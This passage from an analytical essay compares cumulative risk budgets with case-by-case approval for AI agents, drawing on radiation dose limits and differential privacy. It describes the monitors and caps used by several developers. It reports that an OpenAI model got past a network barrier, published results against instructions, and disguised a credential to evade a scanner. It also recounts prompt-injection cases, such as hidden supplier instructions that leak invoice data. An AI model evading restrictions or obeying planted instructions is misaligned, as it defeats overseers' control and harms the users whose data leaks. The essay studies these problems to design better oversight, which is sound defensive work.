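The agent could also reach the best plan by deciding case by case, if each expected outage carried a penalty in hours. At 200 hours per outage, the penalty for using the fast method is 2 hours for the customer database and 4 for each of the others. The time saved exceeds the penalty for the first two but not for the archive. Algorithms for these problems often raise the penalty until the plan fits within the ceiling.

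In a full decision process, each action also changes the situation the agent faces next, so it can be worth saving part of the budget for later. The ceiling applies only to the average over many runs, so an agent that stays within it could still cause two outages in one unlucky job.

### The privacy budget

Adding up the risk of each action can also miss harm that the actions cause only in combination. Suppose a company publishes the total salary of its 50 employees, and then the total for the 49 who joined before this month. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's pay, but the difference between them is the newest employee's exact salary.

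Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits such leaks by adding random noise to every answer. Its strength depends on a number called ε. For any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible answers, the method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.1, including one person's record makes any answer at most about 1.1 times as likely, so a single answer reveals very little about that person. But someone who asks the same question 100 times can average the answers, which cuts the noise to about a tenth.

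The privacy budget exists to stop this. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive answers add up, so 20 answers at 0.1 each total 2, and the factor of 1.1 becomes 7.4. A company with a budget of 1 could give ten such answers and would then have to refuse the eleventh, however harmless it looked. More advanced accounting gives a lower total for many answers, but the total still rises.

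A privacy budget protects people much less if it keeps resetting. In 2017 Tang, Korolova and colleagues found that Apple's system for collecting data from Mac computers allowed each user a total privacy loss (ε) of up to 16 a day, and that this allowance reset daily. Over months of contributing data, someone's total privacy loss could far exceed the daily limit.

### Caps on spending, rate and time

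Budgets for today's agents mostly limit money and computing rather than risk. Docker's *Budget*, part of the software company's documentation for running agents, describes limits on spending, working time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Docker sets no limits by default, but a user might allow $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. The run stops when the agent crosses any of these limits, and the user must edit the settings to raise that limit.

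An agent can start helper agents, and they all share one budget for the run. If each helper had its own $0.50, the main agent could spend $5 by starting ten. Docker also counts spending across the whole session, because a limit that reset with every message would not cap the total.

An agent can still exceed its caps. The software checks them only between turns, so the agent can overshoot by whatever the current turn uses. A model without a listed price counts as free towards the spending limit. The counters also reset to zero when the server restarts, even if the user resumes the same conversation.

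Claude Code has similar limits for unattended runs. Anthropic's documentation lists a limit on the number of turns, and *When the Docs Fall Short*, a blog post by the programmer LinuxJedi, describes one on spending. The post also describes subscription allowances, which limit how fast a subscriber can use the service and reset in full every five hours and every week.

Such caps can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or running up a large bill. They offer poor protection against a single destructive action, because a command that deletes a database costs almost nothing to run. Claude Code has one limit that relates more closely to risk. After the automated checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and hands control back to the user or, in an unattended run, the program ends.

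### Monitoring whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company no longer relies on checking single actions. It had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past the barrier between it and the internet, then posted its results on a public site, although it had been told to share them only inside the company.

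In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concludes that every step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. A cap on spending or on the number of actions would not reliably prevent such outcomes, because the harm depends on how the steps combine.

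OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops, looking for signs that the model is evading a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a few situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't publish a detection rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the test gives only a rough idea of how well the monitor works.

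Other developers' checkers also assess more than one step at a time. Anthropic's checker treats several linked commands as a single action, and if an agent writes a program and runs it, the checker assesses what the program would do. After a helper agent finishes its task, and before the main agent receives the results, the checker reviews everything the helper did. Anthropic added this review because a helper might start with a harmless task and then read a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

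Monitoring a sequence requires a record of all its steps, which the company that supplies the model may not have. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it analyses the agent's actions one at a time. The customer who built the agent is better placed to record and check the whole sequence.

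## When case-by-case approval suits AI actions better than a cumulative budget

The ICRP exempted patients from dose limits because of particular facts about medical exposure. The same reasons apply to an AI agent's actions if those facts hold for them too. Otherwise, approving each action separately may leave people unprotected.

### Earlier comparisons with exposure limits

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, compares AI with industrial chemicals and ionising radiation. It argues that some harms from AI may build up at low doses and raise the risk for everyone exposed, without anyone being able to tell which people were injured. One lesson it draws from environmental health regulation is to estimate a risk separately from deciding how much risk to accept. The analogy is imperfect, as the essay acknowledges, because the physics of radiation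 is stable, whereas a minor change to an AI model can alter how safe it is.

Other authors have borrowed cumulative budgets from engineering, insurance and computer security. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an unsigned website, describes how engineers divide a target such as one failure per billion flight hours among the parts of a system. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each of an agent's actions as a small insured risk and charges it to a reserve that runs down. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) revives a 2004 proposal from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, for a computer system to add up the risk of each access and compare the total with a threshold. Du and colleagues think this suits agents better than human users, because agents act at machine speed and punishment doesn't deter them.

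None of these works builds on the exemption of patients, so the conditions below are an inference from the medical case. AI developers have not adopted them as a test.

### Five conditions drawn from medicine

Case-by-case approval is enough for an agent's actions if:

- **Whoever bears the risk gets the benefit.** A patient receives both the radiation and the diagnosis, unlike a nuclear worker.
- **Earlier actions don't raise the risk of the next one.** Under the linear no-threshold model, a patient's twentieth scan adds no more cancer risk than the first.
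- **Benefits vary widely, and the approver can judge them at the time.** A cap would then block some of the most valuable actions, such as a scan of a new lump in a lymphoma patient's neck.
- **The approver is competent, accountable and independent of whoever makes the request.** A clinic that loses money whenever it turns down a scan isn't fully independent.
- **Nobody chooses the requests so that harmless-looking steps combine into harm.** Medicine rarely has to worry about this, because a patient's illness largely determines which scans the doctor considers. An attacker who can influence an agent may do it deliberately.

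### Why a cap can only lose value if all five hold

Let b be the expected benefit of an action and h its expected harm, in the same unit. The approver allows the action only if b is greater than h. If the effects of n approved actions simply add up, their total value is:

V = (b₁ − h₁) + (b₂ − h₂) + … + (bₙ − hₙ)

Each action's bracket is positive, so removing any action lowers V. A cap can only remove actions, not add or improve them, so it either leaves V unchanged or lowers it.

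Suppose an agent corrects a company's customer records. Each correction saves $1 of staff time and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an error that costs the company $10,000, so the expected harm is 10 cents and the net value is 90 cents. If a cap stopped the agent after 20,000 of 100,000 corrections, the company would avoid $8,000 of expected harm but lose $80,000 of savings.

Over 100,000 corrections, at least one costly error is more likely than not. This isn't a reason to stop, because the company has already included the expected cost of such errors in each correction's net value.

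The argument for case-by-case approval depends on three conditions. The approver must be competent and able to judge benefits, so that each approved action does more good than harm. The user must bear the harm, because subtracting other people's harm from the user's benefit would hide their loss. And the actions must not make one another riskier or combine into something new, or their separate net benefits would no longer add up to the total.

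### When the approver is wrong

If each correction saved only 5 cents, the agent would lose 5 cents every time, and an approver who still believed the saving was $1 would keep approving them. After 100,000 corrections the loss would reach $5,000, whereas the cap would limit it to $1,000 even if nobody noticed the mistake.

People are likely to make such mistakes when they approve too many actions. In Anthropic's tests, reviewers missed dangerous commands more often after many prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue mathematically, with a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more actions are referred. A checker that refers every doubtful action to a person can therefore let more harm through than one that refers only the worst.

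*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. It also advises companies to insert known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the workload is too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. The maximum workload is also a cumulative limit, but it protects the reviewer's judgement and does not limit the agents' total risk.

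Approvers also need information that the agent can't alter. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might tamper with the record of harm so that a harmful action appears harmless. A checker that learned only from that record would keep approving that action.

### When other people bear the harm

Suppose an agent sends sales emails that each earn its user 2 cents and waste 5 cents' worth of the recipient's time. The user will approve every email, although each does more harm than good. A limit of 1,000 a day would reduce the damage but wouldn't make any of the emails worthwhile. An approver who also counts the recipients' time would be better.

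Even a worthwhile activity can put too much of the harm on a few people. The forever-chemicals essay gives the example of software that consistently ranks certain job candidates lower. One low ranking may do an applicant little damage, but the same software might rank that applicant at 50 employers. A cap on each employer's use wouldn't help, because each employer could stay well below it. The ICRP's dose limits address this problem by applying to the total dose one person receives from all regulated sources. An equivalent limit for AI would require tracking each applicant across employers, which would raise the same record-keeping problems as a lifetime register of X-rays.

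### When harmless steps combine

*SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting such failures, gives an example. Reading an internal document or sending an email may each be safe on its own, but if an agent reads a document that contains passwords and then sends an email, the passwords may leak.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people notice such combinations. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the sending tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

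The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four displays, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
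| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but with only 20 people per display, the adjusted difference between the summary and the full log could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the summary to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

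An automated monitor that traced where each file's contents came from did better, detecting 89% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

Case-by-case approval can therefore catch some combinations, as long as the approver sees the history. A cap on the number of actions would do little to prevent the invoice leak. The agent needs only a few steps to copy the rows and send them, so a cap low enough to stop the leak would probably stop the legitimate job too.

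### When society limits the total risk

Under the expected-value argument, a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that earns $5 million a year and has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. Each agent's expected harm is $1 million a year, less than it earns, so every agent passes the expected-value test. Together, though, they have roughly a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster each year. Voters could reasonably reject that risk, even for an expected net gain of $4 billion a year, because no payment would bring back people killed in a disaster.

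The calculation fails for a harm such as human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, notes that the severity then seems infinite, so even a negligible probability outweighs any benefit. The paper points to the British regulatory principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop reducing a risk once the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This resembles optimisation in radiological protection, which also doesn't by itself limit the total.

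A total limit would also not determine whether a use is acceptable at all. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous risk monitoring, divides a maximum risk among an AI system's data, hardware and models. It requires an organisation to check first that the intended use is permitted, since the EU AI Act prohibits some uses regardless of how much of the risk budget remains.

### Diagnostic queries for a consenting user

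Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why the shop's website has become slow. The agent may read the site's logs and the shop's database, but it can't change anything.

The owner bears most of the risk and gets the benefit. The shop loses more sales if a query slows the site further, but it recovers sales if the agent finds the fault. Customers bear the risk to their personal data, though, and they haven't agreed to let an agent read it. The owner can avoid exposing that data by giving the agent access to the timing records but not to names and addresses.

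Reading data leaves the database unchanged, so the hundredth query is no riskier than the first if the agent runs them one at a time. Fifty large queries at once could bring the site down, so the agent needs a limit on simultaneous queries but not on the lifetime total. Similarly, Chen's scheme deducts nothing from the risk reserve for actions that only read data, and has a separate budget for reads.

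Most queries find nothing, but one may reveal the fault. The agent can explain what a query would test, so the owner can judge whether it's worth running. An arbitrary cap of 50 queries could stop the agent just before the one that would find the fault.

The owner may not be able to read database code, but doesn't need to if the agent's account has no permission to change data. The database will reject any attempt, so the worst outcome is a slow website, and the approver needs much less skill.

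An attacker could still plant instructions in the logs, for example by sending the site a specially written web request. The agent might then collect passwords from one file and try to send them elsewhere. The owner can prevent this by blocking outgoing messages or approving each one separately. With that safeguard and no access to customers' data, the agent meets all five conditions well enough that a cumulative risk budget would add nothing useful.

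### Changes to shared infrastructure

Suppose an agent manages servers that eight teams in a company share. It restarts programs, changes settings and deletes old data. The team that requests a change gets most of the benefit, but a mistake could stop the other seven teams from working. The requesting team's approval is therefore not enough, and someone who answers to all eight teams should approve the change.

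Earlier changes can make the next one much more dangerous. If a service has six servers and needs four, the agent can safely take one or two offline, but taking a third offline causes an outage. An approver who sees the current state will refuse the third request. But if three teams make requests at once, three approvers could each see six working servers and approve. Du and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which an attacker's log entry makes an agent restart a program repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together they keep the program offline.

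A hard limit of two servers offline at a time would prevent the outage. Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, has such a setting, called a pod disruption budget. The allowance returns when a server comes back online, much as skin can tolerate more radiation once it has recovered.

The benefits of server changes vary as widely as benefits do in medicine. One change might tidy up unused files, while another closes a security hole that attackers are already using. If tidying had used up a monthly limit on changes, the company would have to delay the urgent repair. This is a good reason to limit how many servers are offline at once instead of how many changes are made each month.

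The approver needs to know how the systems depend on one another, and often can't reverse a mistake. Chen's scheme therefore records a proposed deletion by default instead of carrying it out, and passes to a person any action that commits an outside party. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly reserves irreversible actions for human review, and adds that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and roll back its changes.

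Changes that seem harmless on their own can also combine by accident to cause harm. One team might ask the agent to keep backups for a week instead of a year, and another might ask it to delete old records that it believes are in the backups. Together, these changes destroy the only copy of the records. An approver who reviewed both changes together could catch this, but a cap on the number of changes probably wouldn't, because there are only two.

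This agent clearly meets only part of one of the five conditions, the wide variation in benefits. It needs both case-by-case approval and hard limits on the shared quantities that people can define and measure, such as the number of servers offline.

### The case for a hard budget

A hard budget doesn't require anyone to judge each step, so it still works when the approver is tired, deceived or mistaken. It can also stop a group of agents from taking actions that add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole.

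Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, demonstrate this with a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to have at most $250,000 at risk in a trading day. When a supplier's prices jumped, many agents decided to buy at once. Every order was within its own limit, but the total at risk averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept. A shared budget kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs by reserving part of the budget before each order went through and refusing any order that would exceed what was left.

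With 1,000 agents and no shared budget, the total reached 48 times the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the limit at $250,000 while the number of agents grew twentyfold, which makes that figure less surprising. A circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once losses reach the limit, is a more useful comparison. With it, the total ended slightly over the limit when the breaker received information instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when the information came late, because by then the agents had already placed orders they couldn't undo.

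A shared budget also limited the damage from an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. It let through $459,000, whereas the separate checks let through the full amount.

In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting the number of steps an advanced agent may take on its own. Osogami argues that developers can identify and remove individually harmful actions, but can't be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of harmless ones is safe. Regulators could start with short sequences and allow slightly longer ones once experience shows that the short ones are very low risk. The rule is attractive because an agent can count its actions even when nobody can fully observe their effects.

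Osogami's rule would replace case-by-case approval of actions with case-by-case approval of limits. Its weakness is that each extension would look almost the same as the last, so a regulator who approved 1,000 small extensions, one at a time, could reach a dangerous length without ever seeing a clear reason to refuse.

### The case against a hard budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget was safe partly because it blocked a lot of useful work, letting through only 14% of the purchases during the price jump. It also left about half of the company's tolerance unused, because it charged each order for a near-worst-case loss of 52% of its price, while the average loss was 25%. In the basic version, the first orders to arrive succeed, and these may not be the ones the company needs most.

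A budget also needs a unit of risk. Effective dose is a rough measure for one patient, but it lets a hospital add the dose from a chest CT to the dose from an abdominal CT. No comparable unit covers a lost file, an hour's outage and a signed contract. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for harms that don't share a unit, but someone then has to set and justify each limit. Chen thinks some actions can't be priced, because no reserve can give a company the power to cancel an obligation to somebody else.

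Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that the budget limits only predicted losses. Real losses can be larger if someone misclassifies an action or many orders fail for the same reason. Whoever sets the predicted loss for each action therefore has to be competent and independent, just as an approver does.

Some systems described as having a budget don't limit total harm. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate mobile phone apps, lets a user limit harmful actions to an average of 1% of those the agent carries out alone. At that rate, an agent could be expected to do harm 100 times in 10,000 such actions.

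Adding up past risk can also make less sense for an agent than for a patient. A scan may cause cancer decades later, so its risk remains part of the patient's total. If an agent moves a database and everything works the next day, most of the move's risk has passed. Counting it against the agent's budget until the end of the year would restrict later work without preventing any harm. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design partly avoids this by restoring the budget used for cancelled actions and renewing the whole budget after a set period.

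### Approving the plan and reviewing the total

Medicine offers a middle course between case-by-case approval and a cumulative budget. A doctor can justify a series of scans in advance, the hospital can record the doses, and an unusually high total can prompt someone to review the case. For an AI agent, the user would approve a whole plan, software would record running totals, and a high total would prompt a review without automatically ending the work.

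Approving a plan lets the user see how the steps fit together before any of them happens. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than individual prompts. Some of those rejections may have been about style or cost rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people give plans more attention. The user should have to approve any later step that departs from the plan.

The recorded totals should reflect what could go wrong, such as records changed, messages sent or money committed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends reporting violations at each step and the share of tasks with at least one violation. An average over many steps can look safe even when a rare chain of steps is disastrous.

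Du and colleagues have built software called RATION that works in a similar way. It counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or affect outsiders, and the text it processes. For each type of task, it sets a threshold that 95% of ordinary past runs stayed below. When an agent is about to cross a threshold, the software holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider. It blocks outright any action that would break a limit the user set, such as "at most three emails". On the hardest of four sets of tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, with no loss of useful work. The tests used the blocks and thresholds together, so the thresholds may account for only part of that drop.

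RATION's reviews are weaker than medical ones because the agent reviews itself. An attacker who has already misled the agent may mislead it again when it reconsiders. The threshold also rises by half after each review, so a limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then about 68. Du and colleagues suggest that the system could refer the action to a user when one is present, which would make the review more independent.

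The agent that corrects customer records illustrates the value of an independent review. Suppose there's a 10% chance that its checker has misunderstood the task, in which case each correction does $5 of net damage. Otherwise, each correction is worth 90 cents, as before. The table compares three policies, assuming that a review always finds this misunderstanding.

| Policy | Result if the checker is right | Result if the checker is wrong | Expected result |
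|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 100,000 corrections | $90,000 | −$500,000 | $31,000 |
| Hard stop after 20,000 | $18,000 | −$100,000 | $6,200 |
| Review after 20,000, then continue if all is well | $90,000 | −$100,000 | $71,000 |

A hard stop reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. It beats having no limit only if the chance of a mistake is above about 15%, and then it would be better not to start unless someone can review the work. A review does better than a hard stop because the reviewer can use what the first 20,000 corrections revealed. Even if the reviewer caught only half of such mistakes, the expected result would be $51,000, before the cost of the review.

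Before approving the next action, reviewers should find out whether the earlier actions brought the expected benefits, who bore any harm and whether the remaining steps could combine badly. They shouldn't treat a high total as a reason to refuse, which would repeat the sunk-cost mistake that doctors make with past radiation. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA) likewise says that diagnostic reference levels and dose constraints are not limits and "must never be considered as such". *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for agents in finance, similarly gives the agent a warning about accumulated risk as evidence and leaves it free to continue, change its plan or refuse.

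The response can also become stricter in stages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes that a chatbot first ask what the user intends, then require extra confirmation, then switch to a more cautious model. The chatbot would end the conversation only if the risk persisted.

A hard budget with exceptions comes close to this arrangement. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an authorised person can approve an action beyond the budget and charge it to a separate, audited allowance. The main remaining difference is what happens when no reviewer is available. An agent running diagnostic queries can reasonably continue until someone replies, because waiting may do more harm than another query, but an agent about to delete shared data should wait.
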